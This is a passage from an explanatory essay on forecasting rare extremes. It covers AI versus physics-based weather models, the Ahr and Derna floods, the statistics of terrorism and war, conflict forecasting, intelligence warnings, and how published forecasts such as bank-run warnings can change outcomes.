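The version without strong cyclones failed badly. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, it forecast that the storm would weaken and then recover to at most a moderate Category 3, while almost all the forecasts from the other two versions reached Category 5. Yet all three were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual average scores.

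The network did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data. It could then forecast Category 5 storms in that basin with some skill, evidently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. The danger is therefore greatest for an event that has no precedent anywhere.

Later studies used newer models and disagreed about record-breaking weather. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the leading physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than three AI models. The further an event exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

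Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and are trained to forecast the average of what might happen. Suppose the record is 38°C and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C. The average is 37°C, so such a model will not forecast a record, even though the chance of one is 50%. A single physics-based run will give something like 34°C or 40°C, so it will sometimes forecast a record.

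Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the physics-based ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with AI ensembles, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, against 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Google's model also had a 24% better Brier score for records three days ahead, which is a fairer measure because it penalizes false alarms as well as misses. A standard statistical correction reduced the ECMWF ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but its scores for extremes remained worse than the AI models'.

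This is good evidence that the best AI ensembles can forecast local heat records, but weaker evidence that they can forecast unprecedented events. A "record" here is the highest temperature since 1979 for one place, calendar month and hour, and the network has probably learned from hotter days elsewhere. The study also covers only one year and doesn't include rain.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the disagreement between single-forecast studies. The physics-based model tended to score better when the evaluation covered only the extremes that happened, and the AI models generally scored better when it also penalised false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly misses, while the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang also led the April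 study.

AI now clearly forecasts the position of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models do. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's model forecast location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. One reason may be that the historical data used to train such models understate those winds. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a version also trained on records of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The company reports that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, this version gained about a day of lead time in forecasting both strength and track.

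The National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in 2025, and Google's slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead. Google now runs its model 1,000 times for each cyclone, so an outcome the model gives a 1% chance should appear in about ten runs. More runs can't correct an error they all share. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the model placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. That is a single success, and NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists Isaias as the year's only Atlantic hurricane.

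ECMWF runs a physics-based model and an AI model side by side, and upgraded both in May 2026. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the AI model's errors are typically 5–15% lower, though it makes cyclones too weak. The AI model divides the world into squares about 31 km across, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model. Forecasts for narrow valleys need fine detail, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model "indispensable" for it.

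AI flood models have done better than FourCastNet at extrapolating beyond their training data. Jonathan Frame and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network trained without the larger floods on American rivers still predicted them better than the US government's physics-based model. In 2024 Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported that their network predicted extreme floods on ungauged rivers five days ahead about as reliably as a leading global system did on the day. Both networks learned from many rivers at once, so a flood that is new to one river may resemble an earlier flood on another.

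### The Ahr valley, July 2021

On the night of 14 July 2021 the Ahr, a small river in western Germany, rose several metres above its previous recorded maximum. Heidenreich, Murdock and Thieken (2025), in *Does Warning Performance Vary Between Administrative Districts and Across Watersheds*, count 190 deaths in Germany from that month's floods. About 135 of them were in the Ahr valley.

The large-scale forecast was good. In Global Issues' *Europe’s Catastrophic Flooding Was Forecast Well in Advance* (2021), Hannah Cloke, a hydrologist who works with the European Flood Awareness System, says the system's forecasts on 9 and 10 July gave a high probability of flooding in the Rhine catchment from 13 July. But the system sends its bulletins to experts, and regional and local authorities have to turn them into public warnings. The probability was also for the Rhine catchment, so people in a village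 on the Ahr couldn't tell from it what to expect there.

The local forecast came later and changed more. On the afternoon of 14 July the state's flood office forecast a level of more than 5 metres at the village of Altenahr, where the record was 3.7 metres. In the early evening it lowered the forecast to about 4 metres, then raised it again. The flood destroyed the gauge that evening. The district did not order people near the river to leave until shortly after 11 p.m., when villages upstream were already under water.

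The lowered forecast was a serious error and may have reassured officials. But even 4 metres would have been a record, so the forecasts gave enough reason to evacuate the lowest streets hours earlier.

The official flood maps had also understated the long-run risk. They were based on measurements that began in the 1940s, so they left out disastrous floods in 1804 and 1910. Researchers have since estimated that the 1804 flood was about as large as the one in 2021. Residents who checked the map for an extreme flood could reasonably have believed that their houses were safe.

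### Derna, September 2023

The rain that Storm Daniel brought to Libya was less exceptional than the disaster that followed. On the night of 10 September 2023, the storm filled two dams above the city of Derna. The dams overflowed and collapsed, and the flood killed more than 6,000 people, according to *Modelling and Validation of the Derna Dam Break Event* (2024), though estimates of the toll vary.

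*Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster* estimates that rain and flooding on this scale return every few decades. If they return every 40 years on average, the dams, built in the 1970s, had about a 68% chance of facing at least one such flood within 45 years. The paper also calculates that the dams' collapse made the damage nearly 20 times greater than it would have been without dams.

In a 2022 paper, Abdelwanees Ashoor, a hydraulic engineer at Omar Al-Mukhtar University, had estimated runoff in the valley above Derna with the Soil Conservation Service method. In the formula above, if hard, bare ground holds half as much water (S falls from 60 to 30), the runoff from 100 mm of rain rises from 52 mm to 71 mm. In the paper, he warned that a flood like that of 1959 could bring down the dams and called the situation "dangerous", according to The San Juan Daily Star's *Dire warnings about Libya dams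 went unheeded*.

The warning was useful without a date, because repairing the dams or keeping the reservoirs low would have reduced the danger whenever the storm came. Officials knew that the dams needed repairs, but years of civil war had left Libya with two rival governments. Libya's weather service warned the authorities of extreme weather about three days before the storm, but a forecast of heavy rain gave residents little reason to expect a wave from two broken dams. Someone would have had to combine the weather forecast with an engineer's knowledge of the dams to predict that wave.

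### From a good forecast to a useful warning

To act on a forecast of 150 mm of rain, residents need to know which streets will flood, how soon and how deeply, and where to go. Cloke, writing for Inter Press Service, argues that they also have to be able to imagine their own house full of water. That is especially hard when the flood will be larger than any they remember.

Each organisation in the chain can also wait for another to act. In *Signals without action*, Da Costa, Ebert and colleagues (2026) studied the July 2021 flood in Luxembourg, where strong early signals were available but authorities did not consistently turn them into timely warnings. A more accurate weather model would have done little to make those warnings more timely.

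Since 2021, Germany and its neighbours have revised their warning thresholds, and some regions have added a level for extreme floods. All of these countries can now send an alert to every mobile phone in an area without requiring an app. Spain had the same technology when floods struck Valencia in October 2024, but officials did not send the alert until many people were already trapped.

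## Terrorist attacks and wars: statistics of violence and an opponent who adapts

Unlike a storm, an attacker can change plans after learning that others are watching, so particular attacks are very hard to predict. Long-run totals are easier to predict because the number of attacks of each size follows a fairly regular pattern over the decades, whichever groups carry them out.

### The odds of an attack as large as 11 September 2001

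In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the September 11 attack on New York was a statistical outlier. (Woodard also worked on the Financial Bubble Experiment.) They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their count, and the next largest, a set of truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500.

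Among attacks that killed at least ten people, the number of deaths roughly follows a power law with μ at 1.4. Attacks at least twice as deadly are therefore about 2.6 times rarer, and about one in 2,600 of these attacks would kill 2,749 people or more. To estimate the chance of such an attack over the whole period, Clauset and Woodard did the following:

1. They removed the New York attack, so that it couldn't influence the curve.
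2. They drew attacks at random from the remaining list, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new list was as long as the old one. Some attacks appeared several times and others not at all.
3. They fitted a power law to the tail of the new list and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths or more.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

The resampling shows how much the answer depends on which few large attacks happened to be in the record. On average, each attack had a 0.0027% chance of being that deadly. Over 13,274 attacks, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or about 30%. Other curves gave different answers:

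| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail starting wherever it fits best | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, tail starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The range is wide mainly because the curves are similar up to about 500 deaths, where there are data, but diverge beyond that. Statistical tests couldn't establish which curve was right. The headline range of 11–35% understates the uncertainty because it covers only the central estimates in the table. When Clauset and Woodard analysed each type of weapon separately, their estimate was 56%.

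Their more modest conclusion, that an attack this large was not a freak event, is much safer than any of the percentages. It also counts against treating the attack as a dragon-king. In a pure power law with μ = 1.4, the largest event is at least 5.5 times as large as the second largest about 9% of the time.

For 2012 to 2021, they put the chance of another such attack at 19–46% if deadly attacks worldwide continued at about 2,000 a year, and at 4–12% if the number fell to 400. No single attack on that scale followed. This is little evidence for or against the forecasts, because even under the higher one the chance of no such attack was at least 54%.

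The estimate covers the whole world and doesn't identify who will attack, where or when, so it may help an insurer but is almost useless to a police chief. It also reflects what governments were doing to prevent attacks at the time, and wouldn't apply if they stopped.

The calculation assumes that the sizes of attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Paddock notes in *Editorial* (2013) that several statisticians questioned this. Attacks do cluster in time, and Michael Porter and Gentry White modelled those in Indonesia with a model related to ETAS, the earthquake model in which each event can trigger others. This clustering matters little for a 40-year total, but the estimate could be badly wrong if other groups learn from one very large attack how to carry out another.

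### Have great wars become rarer?

Lewis Fry Richardson found in the mid-20th century that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law. For wars between states with at least 7,061 battle deaths, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives an exponent equivalent to μ = 0.53. With that exponent, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer, whereas terrorist attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer. According to the same paper, a war can become large in only three ways: it starts with heavy fighting, it lasts a long time, or the fighting intensifies. Forecasters can observe only the first of these when a war begins.

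No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as either world war. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that this is part of a real decline in violence. Clauset countered in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) that it could still be luck, and that the peace would have to last nearly 100 more years before we could tell statistically. In the past two centuries, two wars between states caused more than 5 million battle deaths each, or about one such war a century. If these wars come at random at that rate, the chance of none in the 81 years since 1945 is roughly 44%.

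Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård reported in 2020 that the distribution of battle deaths probably changed, most likely around 1950. They analysed wars of all sizes, not just the largest, which gave them more data. But a change among moderate wars is good evidence about the largest wars only if the same process produces both. Nuclear weapons may have made the largest wars rarer while making the worst possible war far deadlier, and we can't tell by how much from records of earlier wars.

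Smaller wars have not become rarer. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths, mainly in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. Bartlett (2026), in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, puts the death toll at about 244,600, still the highest since 1994.

### Forecasts for particular countries

The Peace Research Institute Oslo, known as PRIO, and Uppsala University run a public forecasting system called VIEWS (formerly written ViEWS). It works roughly as follows:

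1. Researchers at Uppsala count the deaths in armed conflicts each month and record where they happened.
2. The system combines these counts with data on politics, the economy, climate and geography.
3. Several machine-learning models estimate from past months how such data relate to later deaths, and the system merges their results.
4. Every month it publishes the expected number of deaths for each month up to three years ahead. It does this for each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 km across.

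The British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), but political sensitivities mean that the researchers rarely learn how.

For 2026, PRIO forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and 4,300 in Sudan. The recorded totals for 2025 had reached about 59,600, 14,000 and 7,200 by late that year. The forecasts are lower partly because they allow for the chance that a war ends. PRIO also reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. These results are hard to judge without knowing how many countries the previous year's list would have gotten right.

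Forecasts with the same average can also carry very different risks. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first includes the possibility of a new war. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, therefore asked 13 teams to give probabilities for the full range of possible death counts. The researchers also scored some very simple forecasting rules on past years, using only data up to the October before each year. The score measures how far the forecast probabilities were from the recorded deaths, per country and month, so lower is better. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the size of the error.

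| Rule | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same as the last known month | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Same spread as the past 12 months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |

"Same as last month" works well until a large war starts or stops. It failed badly in 2023, probably because it projected Ethiopia's very high death toll of October 2022 through the following year, although a peace agreement in November had stopped most of the fighting. The third rule, which the organisers call "conflictology", treats each of the past 12 months as equally likely to repeat.

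The teams submitted their forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before that period began. As of February 2025, PRIO ranked conflictology first for both countries and smaller areas. Anyone could apply this rule with a spreadsheet, yet it was ahead of all the teams' statistical and machine-learning models. The ranking covered only part of the year, and some teams were close behind. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change.

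Newer models have reportedly outscored VIEWS, but in tests on months that had already passed. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, found that slow-moving factors added little to short-run forecasts once their model included recent violence. The model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) used only data on past violence and outscored the 2020 version of VIEWS, which had far more data. Recent violence therefore seems to contain most of the information useful for forecasting a few months ahead, but it can't help in a country that hasn't had any.

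### The hard problem

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) calls outbreaks in countries without recent violence the "hard problem", and tests forecasts of them in countries with no conflict deaths for at least ten years. The chance that killing resumes in the next month is close to 40% just after a conflict and about 0.2% after ten years of peace. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict, so a model can score very well while missing the outbreaks that governments would most like to prevent.

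Mueller and Rauh looked for signs of coming violence in more than 4 million news articles. They used an algorithm to group the words into 30 topics, then calculated what share of each country's monthly coverage concerned each topic. They trained a model on these shares and on the time since the last violence, and tested it month by month from 2005 to 2020 using only earlier data.

A model's score is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a random month before an outbreak than to a random month before continued peace, so guessing scores 0.5. Across all countries, a model using only the history of violence scored 0.92, and one using only news scored 0.84. In the hard cases, the history model fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, while the news model still scored 0.79. Before these outbreaks, newspapers wrote almost twice as much about terrorism as usual and less about subjects like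 trade.

A score of 0.79 is good, but outbreaks are so rare that nearly every warning would still be a false alarm. With that score, a government might catch 60% of outbreaks if it accepted false alarms in 20% of quiet months. Each warning would then raise the chance of an outbreak in the next month from 0.2% to about 0.6%.

### Opponents who hide and change their plans

Unlike a geological fault, an army can hide its preparations, or rehearse them so often that nobody reacts. Suppose that the chance of an attack is 0.1% a week, and that troops gather at the border before 90% of attacks and in 1% of quiet weeks. When they gather, the chance of an attack is about 8%. If the opponent starts holding exercises there in 20% of quiet weeks, the chance of an attack when troops gather falls below 0.5%, even though the troops are as dangerous as before.

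Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973. Israel had partly mobilised that May, at considerable cost, and no attack came.

Attackers also change targets. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Attackers who learn which signs defenders watch for can avoid showing them, which is one reason governments often send terror warnings only to officials.

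Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. In one from September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of warships in the harbour. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter called such clues *signals*, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around them *noise*. In hindsight the message looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too, and much of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan was also preparing. The navy's war warning of 27 November listed possible targets there and didn't mention Hawaii. The army's commander in Hawaii left his aircraft more vulnerable to bombing by having them parked close together, because he expected sabotage and wanted them to be easier to guard.

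Wohlstetter argued that signals were easy to separate from noise only after the attack on Pearl Harbor, much as seismologists can identify a foreshock only after the larger earthquake. The historian David Kahn objected in 1991 that the Americans had too little evidence, not too much, because Japan kept its target out of the messages they could read. Better analysis would help if Wohlstetter is right, but if Kahn is right, only better spying would.

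The signals were far more specific before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. *The New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year earlier. The roughly 40-page document described a rocket barrage, drones to disable cameras and guns along the border, and gunmen crossing on motorcycles, on foot and by paraglider. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. On the night before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza, but this had also happened before without an attack.

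Noise explains the reaction to the SIM cards, but not the reaction to the plan. Many Israeli officers believed that Hamas was neither able nor willing to invade, and a strong enough belief can outweigh almost any warning. If an officer puts the chance of an invasion at 1 in 100,000, evidence that is 100 times as likely before an invasion as at other times raises that estimate only to about 1 in 1,000. Hamas encouraged the belief by staying out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group, Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023.

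Hamas also changed the date. According to minutes of its leaders' meetings that *The New York Times* described in 2024, it had first planned to attack in autumn 2022. An analyst who had discovered that plan and warned of it would have seemed to raise a false alarm.

Large invasions are harder to hide. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, satellites photographed its troops gathering near the border, and the United States warned publicly that an invasion was likely. Several European governments saw the same build-up but doubted that Russia would attack. Some American officials named 16 February as a possible date, but the invasion began on the 24th.

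## How publishing a forecast can change what happens

American officials named 16 February 2022 as the date for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the invasion began on 24 February. Outsiders can't tell whether the officials had the date wrong or whether their warning changed it. Hurricane forecasters don't have this doubt because their forecasts don't affect the storm.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome in three ways:

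- It can change the event. If a regulator announces that a bank may fail, depositors may take their money out and make it fail.
- It can change only the harm. A forecast doesn't affect a fault, but people who leave weak buildings are less likely to die when the earthquake comes.
- It can change an opponent's plan. Attackers who learn that the police are guarding airports may choose a railway station instead.

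A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes the event more likely, and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes the event, or harm from the event, less likely.

### Why sensible depositors join a bank run

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948), who coined the term, imagined a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and by the next day it is insolvent. Merton called this a "reign of error", because whoever started the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict.

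Merton's term covers only beliefs that are false to begin with. The definition above is wider, because a true warning that a bank is weak can also make the bank more likely to fail.

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that depositors can start a run without anyone being foolish. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives an example with numbers, here with years as the periods:

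1. A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank invests the money in projects that return $2 per dollar after two years, but only $1 if the bank ends them after one.
2. After a year, 25 of the depositors will need their money. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be.
3. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two.
4. If only those 25 withdraw early, the bank pays out $32. The other $68 grows to $136, which gives the remaining 75 people $1.81 each.

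The other 75 do better by waiting, but only if most of the others wait too:

| Depositors who withdraw after one year | Amount left for each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $1.16 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

Once depositors expect more than about 56 early withdrawals, waiting pays less than the $1.28 they can withdraw now, so everyone tries to withdraw. The bank can pay only 78 of them in full. Its projects are no worse than before, and each depositor has made a reasonable choice given what the others were doing.

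In this example, a public forecast that 25 people will withdraw would come true if people believed it, and so would a forecast that all 100 will. Diamond and Dybvig list "a negative government forecast" among the things that could start a run. Diamond adds that a newspaper story could start one even if many readers know it is inaccurate, because they may expect other people to act on it.

Two standard remedies give depositors much less reason to react to a frightening forecast. The bank can refuse to pay out more than 25 early withdrawals, which guarantees $1.81 to everyone who waits. Or the government can insure deposits, so that nobody gains by withdrawing first.

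In the model, anything can start a run, even sunspots, if people believe it will. The website Money and Banking points out that sunspots generally don't start runs in practice. Banking crises also follow credit booms much more often than they would by chance, which suggests that real doubts about loans start many runs. The model therefore probably explains why weak banks fail so suddenly better than it explains why sound ones fail.

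### When an accurate public forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a public forecast in ways that make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, interested in election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, interested in prices, showed that an accurate public forecast can exist even when people react to it (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

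Let p be the published probability and R(p) the true probability once people have reacted. The forecast is accurate if

R(p) = p

Mathematicians call such a p a *fixed point*. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that one must exist if R is continuous and bounded, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome and that the outcome stays within fixed limits. For a single probability, a graph shows why. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so the curve of R starts on or above the diagonal line R(p) = p and ends on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

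Publishing a forecast can increase the danger. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a probability p changes that chance to 0.05 + 0.6p. If the regulator publishes 5%, the alarm raises the chance to 8%. If it corrects the figure to 8%, the chance rises to 9.8%. Each further correction is smaller, and the figure settles where p = 0.05 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5%. That forecast is accurate, but the bank is now two and a half times as likely to fail as it would have been without a forecast.

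Suppose instead that a forecast reduces the danger because people take precautions, so that the chance of disaster is 0.20 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. The forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.20 ÷ 1.5, or about 13.3%. But publishing 20% would reduce the chance to 10%, so a forecaster who wants to save lives has a reason to exaggerate. The benefit lasts only until people notice and start to discount the forecasts.

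Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose a town evacuates whenever the published chance of mass deaths is 10% or more, and the actual chance is 20% if people stay and 2% if they leave. Any figure below 10% is too low because people stay, and any figure of 10% or above is too high because they leave. R, the chance that results from each published figure, drops from 20% to 2% at the 10% threshold without meeting the diagonal, where the published and resulting chances would be equal.

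The simplest solution is to publish both forecasts, a 20% chance of mass deaths if people stay and a 2% chance if they leave. Both remain true whatever people do, and comparing them shows residents why they should leave.

An accurate single forecast may also exist if households differ in how much risk they will accept before leaving. Suppose these thresholds are spread evenly between 5% and 15%, and the danger falls in proportion to the number of households that leave. A published forecast of 10.4% would then be accurate, but only about 54% of households would leave.

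Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always be accurate on average by choosing at random between figures. In this town, the forecaster could publish a figure just below 10% on four occasions out of nine and exactly 10% on the other five. The true chance would then average 10%, matching the average forecast. But on those four occasions, the forecaster would leave people in danger to keep the forecasts accurate on average.

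Even when an accurate figure exists, a forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If the 0.6 in the first example were really 0.8, the accurate figure would be 25% instead of 12.5%, and nobody could tell 0.6 from 0.8 after only a few rare disasters. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) further weakens the 1954 result by showing that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

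### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers now study the same problem as *performative prediction*, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). It occurs when a model's predictions affect the data the model will face, which developers usually assume doesn't happen. They may then have to keep retraining the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit the model and the world then shifts in response. The regulator who published 5%, then 8%, then 9.8% was going through this cycle.

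Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a good prediction. A prediction is *performatively stable* if no other would score better on the outcomes that this one produced. It is *performatively optimal* if it scores best when each prediction is judged on the outcomes that it would itself produce. The table applies the Brier score, the average squared error, to the bank whose chance of failure is 0.05 + 0.6p:

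| Published chance | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 65% | 0.35 |

The stable forecast is 12.5%, but the one with the best expected Brier score is 0%, which is false. The Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, but when a forecast affects the event, the forecaster can also improve the score by making the outcome easier to predict.

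Here, the false forecast also happens to make the bank safer, but the incentive can be dangerous. In an example from Perdomo, publishing a forecast of up to 50% makes the true chance one percentage point higher than the forecast, and publishing a higher forecast makes it one point lower. A forecast of 0% makes the true chance 1%, and a forecast of 100% makes it 99%. Both get an excellent expected score of 0.01, while forecasts near 50% get the worst score, 0.25, even though they are also off by only one percentage point. If the event were a bank failure, a forecaster paid for accuracy would do equally well by nearly preventing it or by nearly guaranteeing it.

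Accuracy can't be the only aim when publishing a forecast can change what happens. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the desire to steer people towards a particular outcome, as doctors do when they predict a disease in order to prevent it.

### Senator Schumer's letter about IndyMac

IndyMac was a $32 billion savings bank in California that specialised in mortgages, often for people who hadn't documented their income. On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer of New York wrote to its regulators that large withdrawals could leave it in a "disastrous financial situation", according to KPBS's *Senator's Warning May Have Doomed IndyMac* (2008). The letter became public. IndyMac said customers withdrew roughly $100 million that Friday and Saturday, about 0.5% of its deposits, HousingWire reported. Over 11 business days, they withdrew more than $1.3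 billion, and on 11 July regulators closed the bank.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, the bank's main regulator, called the run the "immediate cause" of the closure and argued that the letter took away the time IndyMac needed to recover (*OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC*, 2008). John Hawke, a former head of another federal bank regulator, told American Banker that leaking the letter was "reckless and grossly irresponsible". Schumer replied that it contained "no new revelations" and that the regulator had been "asleep at the switch", according to the Sun Journal (2008).

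The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) concluded that the run affected when IndyMac failed, but that the underlying cause was the unsafe way it had operated. The inspectors had good evidence:

- In March, three months before the letter, the federal deposit insurer had calculated that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new investment to survive.
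- By May, 12.2% of the $11.2 billion of mortgages that IndyMac had been unable to sell were at least 90 days overdue.
- A regulator said the letter had put off investors, and named a firm that had discussed investing about $1 billion. The firm's head told the inspectors that it had never been seriously interested and that the letter hadn't affected its decision.

The inspectors' account is more convincing than that of the regulator, which was also defending its own supervision. The inspectors put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion, only about 8% of the bank's deposits in March, and a bank that can't survive losing 8% of its deposits is probably close to failure already.

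There was other bad news besides the letter. On 1 July the regulator downgraded IndyMac, which then lost the right to accept deposits through brokers, according to ProPublica. Those deposits had reached $6.9 billion by March. Early the next week, IndyMac disclosed "elevated levels of withdrawals", and its share price fell. One customer, Leon Rousso, grew worried after that fall and persuaded a local charity to withdraw about $250,000, according to KPBS. This was sensible, because federal insurance then generally covered only $100,000. The bank closed the day after the withdrawal.

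The letter probably hastened IndyMac's failure, perhaps by weeks or months, without being the main cause. John Reich, who ran the Office of Thrift Supervision, said nobody would ever know whether IndyMac would have failed without the run. It is also unclear whether the earlier failure did more harm than good. IndyMac might have found a buyer with more time, but the delay might also have added to the deposit insurer's losses, which the insurer later estimated at $10.7 billion.

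### The evidence from bank stress tests

Since 2009, regulators have published the results of *stress tests* on named banks, even when the news is bad. In a stress test, they calculate how much each bank would lose in an imagined severe recession and whether it would still have enough of its shareholders' money to absorb further losses. The result is a conditional forecast, because it gives the losses if a recession comes but not the chance that one will.

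In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published results for 19 of the largest American banking companies and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. No run followed, though critics had feared a panic. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino found that investors had already largely worked out which banks would need money, but hadn't known how much. Shares did worse at banks with larger shortfalls than expected. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner later found that publishing American stress tests moved share prices and increased trading, especially for riskier banks, so the tests evidently gave investors new information.

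This is weaker evidence for publishing warnings on their own. Unlike Schumer's letter, the bad news in 2009 came with a remedy, because the US government had promised to supply any capital the banks couldn't raise privately.

Bank stress tests can also lose credibility by being too lenient. In July 2010 European regulators passed 84 of 91 banks, including Ireland's two largest, but Ireland needed an international rescue four months later. In 2011 regulators passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which needed a rescue within three months.

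The economists Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner argue that whether regulators should publish results for individual banks depends on the state of the whole system. Suppose lenders will fund a bank only if they expect its assets to be worth at least 100, and that eight banks have assets worth 105 and two have assets worth 85. If nobody knows which banks are weak, the average is 101 and all ten keep their funding, so publishing the results would ruin the two weak banks. But if the weak banks' assets are worth only 60, the average is 96 and nobody will lend to any of the ten unless the results are published, which would save the eight strong banks. On this argument, secrecy can be useful in ordinary times, but regulators have more reason to publish when lenders already distrust every bank.

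### Should central banks issue specific warnings?

Supporters of publication can point to how slowly IndyMac's regulator acted. It gave the bank the second-best of five ratings for almost all of 2001 to 2007, and took no enforcement action until June 2008. If examiners' doubts had been public, investors might have demanded higher interest years earlier, while IndyMac still had time to make fewer risky loans. Secrecy also favours well-informed customers, who leave first, over people who trust the bank's good rating. Publishing probabilities also lets outsiders check a central bank's judgement.

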